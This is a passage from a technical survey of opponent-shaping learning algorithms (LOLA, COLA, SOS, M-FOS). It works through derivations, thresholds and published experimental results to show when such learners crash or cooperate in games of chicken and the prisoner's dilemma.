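Hutter also lets the principal choose η, which creates an incentive to escalate in the tandem game. Suppose A uses exact LOLA with η = 0.2 and B uses it with η = 0.1. B eases off once s exceeds 1.31, but A keeps pushing until s reaches 2.11. With equal step sizes, s settles at 1.6 while A's force keeps rising and B's keeps falling. B can stop this by raising its own η to 0.2, but the joint payoff is then −4.69 instead of −0.82. Foerster and colleagues' reassuring result in the prisoner's dilemma concerned deeper models of the opponent, so it doesn't rule out this kind of arms race.

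### Learners with correct models of each other

Letcher suggested that the arrogant behaviour might arise because each LOLA learner falsely assumes that the other is naive. If so, giving each learner a correct model of the other would remedy it.

Willi, Letcher and colleagues (2022) tested this idea in *COLA*. They began with higher-order LOLA, in which a learner at each level assumes that its opponent is one level below. A level-0 learner is naive, a level-1 learner uses LOLA, and a level-2 learner models its opponent as a LOLA learner. If the updates converge as the level rises, each learner ends up predicting the other's step correctly.

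In the tandem game with η = 0.1, two naive learners settle at s = 1, two LOLA learners at 1.31, two level-2 learners at 1.12 and two level-3 learners at 1.19. As the level rises further, s converges to about 1.17, where the joint payoff is −0.40. Correct predictions therefore remove about half of the loss that LOLA causes, but two naive learners still do better.

With η = 1 the updates don't converge, because the predicted step roughly doubles at each level. COLA, which stands for Consistent LOLA, avoids the ladder of levels. It looks directly for a pair of update rules, f_A and f_B, that satisfy

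f_A = η ∇_A V_A(θ_A, θ_B + f_B)

f_B = η ∇_B V_B(θ_A + f_A, θ_B).

Each learner's update rule must be the LOLA step against the update its opponent actually makes. COLA represents the two rules as neural networks and trains them together to meet this requirement as closely as possible.

Willi and colleagues proved that consistent rules can still fail to preserve the stable points of a game. In their counterexample, the tandem game with η = 1, the consistency equations hold if both riders change their force by −2(x + y + 1). On the line x + y = 1, where naive learners would stay, this rule changes each rider's force by −4. They also proved that for any η, a consistent pair of linear rules can preserve at most one point on that line. In their experiments, COLA also failed to settle on the line. They concluded that opponent shaping is arrogant even when it is consistent, and described this as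 a fundamental open problem.

LOLA's assumption about timing is a likely reason. Letcher and colleagues pointed out that LOLA treats the opponent's next step as a response to the learner's new parameters, although the opponent can't see these until the step after. COLA keeps that assumption. When two consistent learners have settled at s = 1.17, each correctly predicts that the other will stay there. But each also calculates that the other would ease off by about 0.15 for every extra unit of force, and counts this as a reason to keep pushing. Both make the same mistake as von Stackelberg's two leaders, each acting as if it moved first.

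Consistent rules are not unique either. In the tandem game with η = 1, changing each force by −(x + y − 2)/2 also satisfies the consistency equations. If A used one rule and B the other, their predictions would be wrong again, so separately trained learners might first have to agree on one. In practice, Willi and colleagues found that repeated training runs gave similar rules. COLA also needs access to the opponent's payoffs and parameters, whereas M-FOS, another shaping method from 2022, makes no assumption about how the opponent learns.

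Consistency had benefits elsewhere. COLA remained stable at values of η where LOLA and SOS diverged. With a high η, it was the only method that reliably led to the fair split in the ultimatum game, and it came close to the best total payoff in the repeated prisoner's dilemma by playing a noisy form of tit-for-tat.

### COLA in a game of chicken

Willi and colleagues also ran the algorithms in one-shot chicken. Each player got 0 if both swerved and −100 if they crashed. If only one went straight, that player got 1 and the other −1. First-order LOLA and SOS crashed. COLA, higher-order LOLA, exact LOLA and competitive gradient descent (2019) all swerved when η was high.

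This is weak evidence that consistency prevents crashes. Exact LOLA swerved although it models its opponent as naive. Competitive gradient descent also swerved, and Willi and colleagues had shown that it amounts to a higher-order form of LookAhead, without shaping. The first-order approximation may matter more, since LOLA swerved only in its exact form. The approximation is reliable only when the opponent's predicted step is small, and that step can be very large with a payoff of −100 and a high η.

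The payoffs also favour caution. Yielding is only 1 worse than mutual swerving, while crashing is 99 worse than yielding. In the mixed equilibrium of this game, each player goes straight 1% of the time, compared with 25% under Hutter's payoffs. This makes it more surprising that SOS and first-order LOLA crash, and less surprising that the others swerve. The reported runs pair each algorithm with itself, so they don't show whether a LOLA learner or a Bully would exploit a COLA learner.

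## The gradients of two opponent-aware learners in one-shot chicken

In Willi and colleagues' runs of one-shot chicken, first-order LOLA and SOS crashed, although SOS was designed to prevent this kind of clash. The short calculations below show why. They apply the papers' formulas to particular payoffs, mostly Hutter's, and do not appear in any of the papers.

### The three terms

Let p be the probability that A goes straight and q the probability that B does. Multiplying each payoff in Hutter's table by the probability of that outcome gives

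V_A = 30 + 10p − 30q − 40pq

V_B = 30 + 10q − 30p − 40pq.

A's naive gradient is again 10 − 40q. B's is 10 − 40p, so A predicts that B will next change q by η(10 − 40p). A's gradient falls by 40 for each unit increase in q, so the anticipation term is −40η(10 − 40p).

In the shaping term, A's payoff changes by −30 − 40p per unit increase in B's probability of going straight, and B's slope changes by −40 per unit increase in A's probability of going straight. Both numbers are negative, so their product is positive.

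| Term | Formula in chicken | When it favours going straight |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | 10 − 40q | q below 1/4 |
| Anticipation | η(1600p − 400) | p above 1/4 |
| Shaping | η(1200 + 1600p) | Always |

A's full gradient is the sum of the three:

10 − 40q + η(800 + 3200p).

B's gradient is the same with p and q exchanged. The shaping term never pushes A towards swerving, and it grows as A becomes more aggressive. Exact and first-order LOLA are identical here because V_A is linear in q.

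### When the crash becomes stable

At the crash, p and q are both 1 and each learner's gradient is −30 + 4000η. If η is below 0.0075, both gradients are negative and both learners back off. If η is higher, both gradients are positive and neither learner leaves the crash.

At the threshold, each learner predicts that the other is about to lower its probability of going straight from 1 to 0.775. Swerving would still be the better action against an opponent at 0.775, so this predicted drop provides only part of the push toward going straight. The rest comes from the shaping term, which accounts for the further drop that A expects to cause by going straight.

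The outcome in which one learner yields remains stable for a while above this threshold. Suppose A always goes straight. B's gradient is then −30 + η(800 + 3200q), which is zero at

q = (30 − 800η) / 3200η.

B continues towards swerving if it goes straight less often than this break-even point, and towards the crash if it goes straight more often. The break-even point falls as η rises and reaches zero at η = 0.0375. Above that value, both gradients are positive for every combination of p and q, so both learners end up going straight wherever they start.

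Between the two thresholds, the result depends on the starting point. If the learners' actual steps are very small, the sum u = p + q and the difference d = p − q follow separate equations:

du/dt = 20 + 1600η + (3200η − 40)u

dd/dt = (40 + 3200η)d.

The path that reaches p = 1 at B's break-even point separates the starting points that end in a crash from those that don't. The last column below gives the area on the crash side plus its mirror image, which covers starting points where B is ahead.

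| η | Break-even q when A always goes straight | Share of all starting points that end in a crash |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | None, B always backs off | 0% |
| 0.01 | 0.69 | 16% |
| 0.02 | 0.22 | 75% |
| 0.03 | 0.06 | 95% |
| 0.04 | None, B never backs off | 100% |

Learners are most at risk of crashing when they start with similar probabilities. If they start at exactly the same probability, they crash at any η above 0.0075.

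The upper threshold depends on the formula allowing forecasts outside the range 0 to 1, which is questionable. When A always swerves, B always goes straight and η is 0.0375, A predicts that B's probability of going straight will rise to 1.375. If A capped its forecast at 1, a small change in A's strategy would not change the forecast, and A would keep swerving. With capped forecasts, the outcomes in which only one player swerves stay stable at every η. The cap doesn't change the lower threshold, because the forecast there is 0.775, which is below the cap.

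Whether an η of 0.0075 is large depends on the payoffs. Multiplying every payoff by ten divides both thresholds by ten. Making only the crash worse also lowers the first threshold. If each player loses 300 in a crash instead of 30, the crash becomes stable at about η = 0.0015, because each learner predicts a much larger retreat by the other. The same change makes players more cautious in the mixed equilibrium, however.

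### One pair, step by step

The two naive learners in the first section started from probabilities of 0.20 and 0.24 and ended up with A swerving and B going straight. Here both learners start from those probabilities but use LOLA, with η = 0.02 and an actual learning rate of 0.005, so each looks about four of the other's steps ahead.

For A's first step, the naive term is 10 − 40 × 0.24 = 0.4, the anticipation term is 0.02 × (320 − 400) = −1.6, and the shaping term is 0.02 × (1200 + 320) = 30.4. These sum to a gradient of 29.2, so A's probability rises by 0.005 × 29.2 = 0.146. B's gradient is 33.4, so its probability rises by 0.167.

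| Steps taken | A's p | B's q | A's naive term | A's anticipation term | A's shaping term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.4 | −1.6 | 30.4 |
| 1 | 0.35 | 0.41 | −6.3 | 3.1 | 35.1 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.60 | −13.9 | 8.2 | 40.2 |
| 3 | 0.68 | 0.82 | −22.7 | 13.7 | 45.7 |
| 4 | 0.86 | 1.00 | −30.0 | 19.5 | 51.5 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | −30.0 | 24.0 | 56.0 |

After the first step, A's naive term pushes it towards swerving more strongly each time, but the other two terms grow faster. As A becomes more aggressive, it predicts a larger retreat by B and a larger benefit from causing one. B never retreats, but this doesn't affect A's next prediction. A's expected payoff falls from 22.9 at the start to −30.

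A's calculation would have been right if B had been a naive learner. B's first step would then have taken it only from 0.24 to 0.25, while A moved to 0.35. From then on B would have done better by swerving more, and A would have ended with 40, although B had the advantage at the start. If η is above 0.0375, LOLA wins against a naive learner from any start, so a principal facing a naive learner should choose LOLA. But a principal facing LOLA does better with a naive learner, which gets 0, than with a second LOLA learner, which gets −30. In the tandem game, by contrast, LOLA was the better choice against both LOLA and SOS.

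### Why SOS doesn't prevent the crash

Removing the shaping term leaves LookAhead, whose gradient in chicken is

10 − 40q + η(1600p − 400).

At the crash this equals −30 + 1200η, which is positive when η exceeds 0.025. So anticipation can keep two learners in a crash without any shaping. Each predicts that the other's probability of going straight will fall from 1 to 1 − 30η. When that predicted probability is below 1/4, going straight is the best reply. Both learners make the same prediction, so both keep going straight.

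This agrees with a general condition in the paper that introduced the method, *Multi-Agent Learning with Policy Prediction*. Zhang and Lesser (2010) proved that two players who anticipate each other in this way reach an equilibrium in any two-player, two-action game, provided they don't look too far ahead. They warned that players who look too far ahead can settle at a point that is not an equilibrium. This can happen when the product of the two players' pq coefficients is positive. In chicken the product is (−40) × (−40) = 1600, and with Hutter's payoffs, Zhang and Lesser's condition becomes η < 0.025.

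The same mistake can also help the players. If both always swerve, each predicts that the other's probability of going straight is about to rise to 10η. When η is above 0.025, this prediction exceeds 1/4, so both keep swerving and the predicted rise never happens. All four pure outcomes, including the crash and mutual swerving, are then stable under LookAhead, and the starting point determines which one the learners reach.

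SOS inherits this behaviour because, with only one parameter per player, its gradient must have the same sign as LookAhead's. At the crash with η = 0.02, the LookAhead gradient is −30 + 24 = −6 and the shaping term is 56. LOLA adds them and gets 50, so its learners keep going straight. SOS lets shaping cancel only half of the −6, which leaves −3, so it helps at this value of η by making both learners back off.

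If η = 0.03, the LookAhead gradient is +6. The shaping term, +84, has the same sign, so SOS adds all of it and gets +90, as LOLA does. The distance rule doesn't reduce this, because it applies only where the naive slopes are close to zero, and at the crash they are −30. Hutter likewise attributes the crashes of first-order SOS in his experiments to its having to agree with the LookAhead gradient, which for a large enough η may no longer favour swerving when both players go straight.

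| Method | Crash is stable if η is above | Every start ends in a crash if η is above |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | Never | Never |
| LookAhead | 0.025 | Never |
| SOS | 0.025 | Never |
| LOLA without anticipation (the 2017 version) | 0.0107 | 0.025 |
| LOLA with both corrections | 0.0075 | 0.0375 |

Letcher and colleagues proved that SOS settles only where the naive slopes are zero, but their proof assumes a sufficiently small learning rate, so it does not contradict this. The table shows how small the rate has to be in this game. The limit on η is more than three times as high for SOS as for full LOLA, but a principal who wants an agent to look many steps ahead will exceed the SOS limit too.

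### Why the prisoner's dilemma gives no warning

In Hutter's prisoner's dilemma, let p and q be the probabilities of defecting. A's expected payoff is then

V_A = 30 + 10p − 30q.

The pq term has disappeared because defecting gains A 10 whatever B does. A's slope is therefore always 10, and B's is too. A can't change B's next step by changing p, so the shaping term is zero. The anticipation term is also zero because A's slope doesn't depend on q.

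A LOLA learner that can choose only a fixed probability of defecting will therefore always learn to defect, however high its η. The payoffs that Foerster and colleagues used have the same property: defecting gains 1 in either case. (In a prisoner's dilemma where the two gains differ, the pq term would not vanish.)

The LOLA learners that learned tit-for-tat could influence each other because their next move depended on the last one. Hutter's learners can do something similar by responding to a prediction of the other's move. In these games, a learner can shape the other only through conditional behaviour, and it has to offer something in return for cooperation.

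In chicken, a learner can influence its opponent without any such offer, because going straight more often makes the opponent more inclined to swerve. This form of pressure has no effect in the prisoner's dilemma, so evidence that a shaping method cooperates there doesn't show how it will behave in chicken.

### Learners that don't adjust probabilities directly

The thresholds above apply to learners that adjust p and q directly. In most experiments, a learner instead adjusts a real number, which a sigmoid function converts into a probability. Willi and colleagues call this number the log-odds. A log-odds of 0 gives a probability of 1/2, and large positive or negative values give probabilities close to 1 or 0.

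When B goes straight with probability q, a small change in its log-odds changes q by q(1 − q) times as much. This factor enters the corrections to A's gradient twice, once in the size of B's predicted step and once in the effect of that step on q. With first-order LOLA, A's gradient becomes

p(1 − p) × {10 − 40q + η[q(1 − q)]²(800 + 3200p)}.

The factor p(1 − p) in front affects only how fast A's probability of going straight changes. The factor [q(1 − q)]² weakens both anticipation and shaping relative to the naive term. It is 1/16 when q is 1/2, about 0.008 when q is 0.9 and about 0.0001 when q is 0.99. The table gives the η at which two learners with the same probability of going straight switch from lowering that probability to raising it.

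| Both go straight with probability | η needed, adjusting probabilities | η needed, adjusting log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.0042 | 0.067 |
| 0.9 | 0.0071 | 0.87 |
| 0.99 | 0.0075 | 76 |

With log-odds and very small steps, the crash is not stable at any η, because the corrections fade as q approaches 1 and the naive term of −30 dominates. If η = 1, two learners that start equal stop at a probability of about 0.91 and crash in 82% of rounds. This point is also unstable, because any small difference between the learners grows until one yields.

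Large steps change the result. In Willi and colleagues' game, where a crash costs each player 100, first-order LOLA's gradient for A is

p(1 − p) × {1 − 100q + 20,000η[q(1 − q)]²p}.

Suppose both players start at a probability of 1/2, the middle of the range from which Willi and colleagues drew their starting points. At the lower of their two reported settings, η = 0.04, the part in curly brackets is −24 and both learners move towards swerving. At the higher one, η = 0.5, it is about +264. With a learning rate of 0.5 as well, one step moves each player's log-odds from 0 to about 33, and the chance of swerving falls to about 5 in 10¹⁵. The naive term now pushes towards swerving, but the factor p(1 − p) makes the gradient so small that the learners would need around four trillion steps to return. SOS takes the same first step, because the LookAhead gradient is also positive and SOS adds the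 whole shaping term.

Exact LOLA applies the sigmoid to B's predicted log-odds, so its forecast is always a possible probability. From the same start, it predicts that B's probability of going straight will fall from 0.5 to about 0.002, whereas the first-order version extends the current slope in a straight line and in effect predicts −1.03. With exact LOLA, A has little left to gain from pushing B further, and the first step raises A's probability of going straight only to 0.57. This plausibly explains why exact LOLA avoided the crash in these runs. Chicken was the only game in which Willi and colleagues found the two versions behaving differently.

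Hutter's learners also use sigmoid parameters and have several each, so his values of η, which range from 0.1 to 100, can't be compared directly with the threshold of 0.0075. Even for a learner with a single parameter, the conversion factor would be 16 at a probability of 1/2 and more than 10,000 at 0.99.

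## Chicken between learners that can predict each other

In the calculations above, learners influence each other only through their learning steps. Hutter's learners can also predict what the opponent will do in the current round and choose their own move accordingly. This transparency makes cooperation possible in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, because a player can cooperate on condition that the other does. Hutter tested whether learners would find such policies by themselves, and whether the same abilities would help them in chicken.

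### How two agents can predict each other

Predictions of this kind can continue forever, because A's prediction of B depends on what B predicts about A, which depends on what A predicts about B, and so on. Hutter prevents this by requiring every agent to have at least a 0.1% chance of choosing its move without a prediction. If both agents predict as often as this rule allows, each prediction in the chain has a 0.1% chance of being the last, so the chain ends with probability 1 and has 1,000 predictions on average.

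In a two-action game, each agent has four probabilities to learn:

| Symbol | Probability of |
|---|---|
| s | Predicting the opponent instead of moving independently (at most 0.999) |
| c | Swerving when it moves independently |
| r | Swerving after it predicts that the opponent will swerve |
| f | Swerving after it predicts that the opponent will go straight |

A's overall probability of swerving, w_A, depends on B's, and B's depends on A's in the same way:

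w_A = (1 − s_A)c_A + s_A[r_A w_B + f_A(1 − w_B)]

These are two linear equations with two unknowns, and the limit on s guarantees a single solution. Hutter can therefore calculate how both agents will behave without running the chain of predictions.

A's prediction is a sample of what B might do, and B draws its actual move separately. The agents' moves are therefore uncorrelated, whereas a shared signal such as a traffic light could correlate them. If both agents swerve half the time, they crash in a quarter of their games, however well they predict each other.

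### A bot that copies its prediction

Hutter took the idea from εGroundedFairBot, a program that Oesterheld introduced in 2019. The bot cooperates with a small probability ε, and otherwise runs its opponent's program and copies the result (Oesterheld, 2022, *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria of the Prisoner's Dilemma*). Two copies of the bot always cooperate, and neither player can gain by submitting a different program. Some earlier programs cooperated only with exact copies of themselves, but εGroundedFairBot also cooperates with programs that look for a proof that their opponent will cooperate.

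In the notation above, the bot has s = 0.999, c = 1, r = 1 and f = 0. Against an opponent that always goes straight, it swerves once in 1,000 games and crashes in the rest.

*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) cites a proof by Oesterheld that games between bots of this type correspond to repeated games. The independent move at the end of the chain acts as the first round, and each prediction leads to the next round. εGroundedFairBot corresponds to tit-for-tat, and Godfather also plays tit-for-tat in chicken.

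An opponent's copying deters a player from going straight in chicken as strongly as it deters defection in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose both players swerve, and B lowers its probability of swerving by one percentage point. B would gain 0.1 against a fixed opponent. But an opponent that copies B also swerves one percentage point less often, which lowers B's payoff by 0.3, so B loses 0.2 overall. Lowering the probability of cooperating by one percentage point in the prisoner's dilemma changes B's payoff by the same amounts.

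So mutual swerving can be an equilibrium between transparent agents, but so can many other outcomes. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* also cites a theorem by Tennenholtz (2004), which shows that programs with access to each other's code can sustain any feasible payoffs above what each player can guarantee itself. In chicken a player can guarantee itself 0, so the theorem covers payoffs of 30 each, as well as 39 for one player and 3 for the other.

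Transparency also doesn't determine who yields. Suppose both agents predict as often as they can and then play the best reply, going straight if they expect the other to swerve and swerving if they expect it to go straight. Each agent moves independently only once in 1,000 times, but the outcome depends on those moves. If their independent moves are the same, each swerves about half the time, for an average payoff of 10. If A's independent move is to go straight and B's is to swerve, A goes straight in every game and B always swerves.

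### Learning to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma

Hutter's learners store their four probabilities as log-odds that start close to zero, so every probability starts close to one half. The learners update after every single-shot game, whereas those of Foerster and colleagues update only after a whole repeated game. Hutter set the actual learning rate to 1 and varied η from 0.1 to 100. He did 100 runs of 1,000 gradient steps per setting.

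In the prisoner's dilemma, learners with a very small η behaved like naive learners and always defected. Mutual cooperation became more common as η rose and was almost certain at about η = 3, where two LOLA learners earned an average of 29.79 out of a possible 30. At higher values of η, mutual cooperation happened less often but was still the most common outcome. SOS produced much the same results.

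The learners only approximated εGroundedFairBot. In runs with η = 1, both learned to reward a predicted cooperation, but they settled into different roles. One often defected when it moved independently, while the other often moved independently and often forgave a predicted defection. Their payoffs were still almost equal, at 29.19 and 28.74.

Hutter explains the roles by considering the best response to an agent that almost always plays like εGroundedFairBot but sometimes moves at random. Cooperating unconditionally does better against this agent than copying, because it avoids retaliation. One learner therefore drifts towards unconditional cooperation, which gives the other an incentive to defect now and then. The shaping term stops this drift before it goes too far.

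Naive learners have nothing to stop their cooperation from decaying. When Hutter started pairs of learners close to εGroundedFairBot, the naive pairs cooperated at first but began to cooperate less after a few hundred steps. The LOLA pairs were still cooperating after 1,000 steps.

### Exact and first-order learners in chicken

Two learners with a small η ended up like naive learners, with one always yielding. Two exact LOLA learners did better at intermediate values of η, and at some of these values mutual swerving was the most common outcome. Exact SOS never differed significantly from the naive baseline. Its limit on shaping, which is meant to prevent harm, also seems to have removed LOLA's modest benefit.

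When Hutter used the first-order versions with a large η, two LOLA learners or two SOS learners now crashed. Each learner's update assumed that going straight would make the other swerve.

As in Willi and colleagues' game, the first-order forecasts leave the range of possible probabilities when η is large. At the start of a game of chicken, B goes straight half the time, and so does A. Swerving is then worth 15 to B and going straight is worth 5, so B's naive step is towards swerving. Hutter's formulas imply the following forecasts for B's probability of swerving after that step:

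| η | Exact forecast | First-order forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| 3 | 0.92 | 1.20 |
| 10 | 0.999 | 2.84 |
| 30 | 1.00 | 7.53 |

The two methods nearly agree at η = 1. At η = 10, the first-order LOLA forecast in effect gives B a 284% probability of swerving. It also overestimates A's influence on B. If A's behaviour makes swerving slightly more attractive to B, the first-order forecast changes almost 400 times as much as the exact one.

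A learner that overestimates its influence this much takes a very large first step. With η = 10, the log-odds of c, the independent swerve, fall by about 69. The log-odds of f, the chance of swerving after predicting that the opponent will go straight, fall by about 111. The log-odds of r, the chance of swerving after predicting a swerve, rise by about 42, and s stays at one half.

After this one step, each learner copies the move it predicts, as εGroundedFairBot does, but goes straight whenever it moves independently. Every chain of predictions ends with an independent move, so both go straight and crash. The probabilities are now so close to 0 and 1 that the remaining 999 steps barely change them, so the learners keep crashing.

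This calculation is for first-order LOLA. In SOS, the LookAhead step can itself favour the crash when η is large, so limiting shaping doesn't prevent it.

The first version of Hutter's paper, from December 2020, used exact LOLA but first-order SOS. Two SOS learners with a high η crashed, each getting the lowest possible payoff, and an SOS learner beat a LOLA learner whatever their values of η. The 2021 revision tested exact and first-order forms of both algorithms and found that the first-order approximation caused the crash. The approximation may also explain why SOS beat LOLA, since a first-order learner overestimates what it can gain by pushing its opponent to yield and so pushes harder.

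### The principals' choice of η

Hutter then treated the choice of η as a game between the principals, who receive their learners' payoffs in the final round. The table shows the row player's average payoff in chicken when both learners use exact LOLA. The error bars extend at most about 4 points either way.

| | Against η = 1 | Against η = 3 | Against η = 10 | Against η = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
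| **η = 1** | 22.50 | 9.80 | 39.99 | 39.60 |
| **η = 3** | 33.00 | 21.17 | 39.39 | 38.80 |
| **η = 10** | 0.00 | 1.00 | 19.94 | 9.83 |
| **η = 30** | 0.40 | 1.20 | 29.43 | 19.66 |

A principal does best with η = 3 whatever the other chooses, apart from a small disadvantage against η = 10 and η = 30 that is within the margin of error. If both principals choose η = 3, each expects a payoff of 21.17, which is close to the average of 20 for naive learners and far below the 30 each would get from mutual swerving.

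These averages combine runs with very unequal payoffs. When η = 3 plays η = 1, the two average payoffs total 42.80. The total is 40 in a game where only one player swerves and 60 where both do. Assuming that none of the 100 runs ended in a crash, the averages fit 72 wins for η = 3, 14 wins for η = 1 and 14 runs in which both swerved.

The same reasoning, applied to the averages and error bars for identical learners, suggests that both swerved in about a quarter of runs at η = 1 and about a sixth at η = 3. These estimates are rough, but they show that exact LOLA was far from reliable at these values. In most of the other runs, one principal got everything.

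In the prisoner's dilemma, a learner gained no such advantage from a higher η. A learner with η = 3 earned 29.37 against one with η = 1, which earned 29.55. An η of 3 was again close to the best choice against every opponent, and two principals who chose it each got almost the full 30. Hutter therefore found no arms race towards higher values, and concluded that transparency with opponent-aware learning makes the prisoner's dilemma a much easier game for the principals.

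The value of commitment again explains the difference between the games. If its opponent makes the best reply, a learner that stops predicting and always defects gets 20 less than it would from mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, and 10 more in chicken.

Hutter saw an SOS learner with η = 3, playing against one with η = 1, gradually stop making predictions and go straight on its independent moves. He compares this to throwing the steering wheel out of the window. A learner that no longer predicts can't respond to anything its opponent might do, so the opponent can't deter it. The learner with η = 1 earned 0.00 in these games, so it gave way every time.

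A fixed εGroundedFairBot would have deterred that strategy, because an opponent that always goes straight earns about −29.9 against it. But a learner can change its policy, and once its opponent has committed to going straight, it earns more by giving way than by carrying out its threat to copy the opponent's predicted move. The threat is therefore reliable only to the extent that the learner would keep crashing rather than give way.

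In the 2020 version of the paper, the principals' choice was itself a game of chicken. SOS learners with η = 1 and η = 30 were best replies to each other, and choosing 30 corresponded to going straight. In the revised results, η = 1 has the advantage instead, earning 37.59 against η = 30. In the LOLA table, the choice between η = 1 and η = 3 looks more like a prisoner's dilemma. Each principal gains by choosing 3, but both do slightly worse when both choose 3 (21.17) than when both choose 1 (22.50), though this difference is well within the margin of error.

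So the principals' game can change completely depending on the algorithm and the approximation. Even where η = 3 is clearly the best choice, the selection problem remains, because a run between two learners with η = 3 still usually ends with one of them yielding.

### How a learner with more foresight can lose

In the LOLA table, a learner with η = 10 earns nothing against one with η = 1, even though a larger η makes a learner look ahead over more of its opponent's steps. Hutter left open the problem of explaining which learner outmanoeuvres which, but the exact forecasts above suggest part of the answer.

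With η = 10, A forecasts at the start that B will swerve with a probability of 0.999. A can barely raise this probability, so it expects little gain from pressuring B. With η = 1, the forecast is 0.71, and the same change in B's incentive shifts it about 30 times as much.

In its first step, the learner with η = 1 therefore lowers its chance of swerving on an independent move from 0.50 to about 0.01, and almost never swerves after predicting that its opponent will go straight. The learner with η = 10 lowers its chance of swerving only to about 0.20 on an independent move and about 0.43 after that prediction. It goes straight more often than before because it expects to win easily, but it does little to make its opponent swerve.

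The learner with η = 10 would now do better by swerving, because its opponent is mostly going straight. The η = 10 learner's probabilities are still in the middle of the range, where the sigmoid lets them change quickly, while those of the learner with η = 1 are close to the edge, where they change slowly. The η = 1 learner would also gain by swerving, but the η = 10 learner is likely to swerve first. As in Littman and Stone's games, the player that adapts more slowly has the advantage.

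At η = 3 the forecast is 0.92, which still leaves enough room for influence that the first step is almost as large as at η = 1. This fits the table, where 1 and 3 both beat 10 and 30. It doesn't explain why 3 usually beats 1, or why 30 does better than 10 when they play each other. Those results must depend on later steps, which are harder to follow because each side has four probabilities.

When η is large, a first-order learner greatly overestimates its influence and pushes far too hard, while an exact learner pushes too little because it assumes its opponent will yield anyway.

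### Repeated rounds instead of predictions

Hutter also ran an iterated version of the games, with a discount factor of 0.99, so that each round counted 1% less than the one before. In chicken, mutual swerving was more common than in the one-shot game with predictions.

Although predictions in the one-shot game correspond to rounds in the repeated game, learners did better in the repeated game, perhaps because they could reward swerving more consistently from the start. Every move after the first can respond to the previous round, so a learner doesn't first have to learn to pay attention to its opponent. In the one-shot game, learners start with s at one half, so at first a chain of predictions contains only two moves on average, and half of all moves ignore the opponent. The experiment doesn't isolate the cause of the difference, however.

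### How far the results extend

The experiments come from a single preprint and cover two algorithms and one set of payoffs for each game. Every policy consists of four numbers. Each learner has exact access to the other's parameters and payoffs, and both take steps of the same size. A learner with less information would have to estimate its opponent's next step, which could make the forecasts worse than those in the tables above.

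The closest thing to a replication is the chicken experiment by Willi and colleagues, who knew Hutter's paper and used its ultimatum game. Their learners had one parameter each and couldn't predict each other's moves. First-order LOLA and SOS also crashed in this experiment, but exact LOLA did not. This supports the finding that the approximation causes the crash, and shows that learners can crash without predicting each other's moves.

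The two experiments differ on what exact LOLA does instead. Willi and colleagues found that it swerved when η was high. In Hutter's games, two learners with η = 10 averaged 19.94, which is what they would get if one yielded in every run. The crash is much worse in Willi and colleagues' game, which may explain the difference, but neither experiment varied the payoffs to test this.

It is also unclear how often real agents would be transparent enough for Hutter's set-up. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) argues that full transparency is often unrealistic, and that agents find it hard to learn to cooperate even when they have it. The paper proposes instead that each agent see only a single number measuring how similar the two agents are. It proves that this allows the same cooperative outcomes as full transparency, and shows in experiments that simple machine-learning methods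 can learn to cooperate.

A number measuring how similar two agents are could help them agree to swerve in chicken, since each could swerve only when the other is similar enough. But an agent that has already committed to going straight has no use for this number, and its opponent would still do better by swerving.

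## Shapers that plan over many of the opponent's updates

LOLA plans for a single learning step by its opponent and never checks whether the opponent took that step. Since 2022, researchers have built shapers that play long sequences of games against a learning opponent and adjust to the payoffs they receive. In chicken, one such shaper can usually make an adaptive opponent yield. There is less evidence on what happens when two of them play each other, and much of it comes from agents that trained together.

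### When a longer view pays

An episode here is the play between two updates of the opponent's policy. Suppose the payoffs are Hutter's and B is a naive learner that starts by going straight 90% of the time and adjusts this probability directly, with a learning rate of 0.005. If A always goes straight, B's probability of going straight falls by 0.15 after each episode. If A always swerves, it rises by 0.05 until it reaches 1.

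| Episode | B's probability of going straight | A's payoff from going straight | A's total so far | A's total if it always swerves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | −23 | −23 | 3 |
| 2 | 0.75 | −12.5 | −35.5 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 0.60 | −2 | −37.5 | 4.5 |
| 4 | 0.45 | 8.5 | −29 | 4.5 |
| 5 | 0.30 | 19 | −10 | 4.5 |
| 6 | 0.15 | 29.5 | 19.5 | 4.5 |
| 7 | 0 | 40 | 59.5 | 4.5 |

Going straight looks worse than swerving if A counts its payoffs over fewer than six episodes. Over 100 episodes, going straight earns A an average of 37.8, while swerving earns almost nothing. LOLA with η = 0.005 looks ahead by only one of B's updates. Its gradient at the start is at most −6, so it would begin to shift toward swerving.

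A player that plans further ahead is therefore harder to deter. If B makes the same plan about A and both carry it out, each gets −30 in every episode.

### A game in which each move is a policy

*Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) turns this kind of planning into an ordinary learning problem. Its method, M-FOS, plays a "meta-game" in which each step is a whole episode of the original game. At each step, M-FOS chooses the policy it will use in the next episode, and its reward is its payoff from that episode. Between steps, the opponent updates its policy as usual. M-FOS learns which choices lead to the highest total payoff over the whole sequence of episodes.

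M-FOS is model-free, meaning that it needs no formula for how its opponent learns and only has to observe what the opponent does next. LOLA does need such a formula, because it differentiates through the opponent's update. In small games such as chicken, a small neural network takes the policies that both players used in the previous episode and produces M-FOS's next policy. Lu and colleagues trained this network with two standard methods and reported the better result.

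In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the longer horizon let M-FOS exploit a naive learner. M-FOS first played tit-for-tat until the learner had become cooperative, then alternated between defecting and a policy that rewarded cooperation only part of the time. The learner's gradient steps were too small to adapt to the switches in time, and it averaged −2.14 per round, although it could have guaranteed itself at least −2 by always defecting. M-FOS averaged −0.51, compared with −1.30 for LOLA against the same kind of learner.

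To do this, M-FOS has to train against the opponent many times, starting each time from the beginning of the opponent's learning. In chicken, this training includes crashes. The Cooperative AI Foundation asks how anyone could train such an agent where a failed episode is dangerous, as with self-driving cars.

### M-FOS in chicken

Lu and colleagues used the same payoffs as the COLA experiment: 0 each if both swerve, 1 and −1 if only one goes straight, and −100 each for a crash. Both players started with random policies and then updated 100 times. M-FOS trained separately against each type of opponent. The table gives both learners' average payoffs for each pairing. M-MAML, a comparison method, learns only its starting policy and then updates like a naive learner.

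| Pair | First learner's payoff | Second learner's payoff |
|---|---|---|
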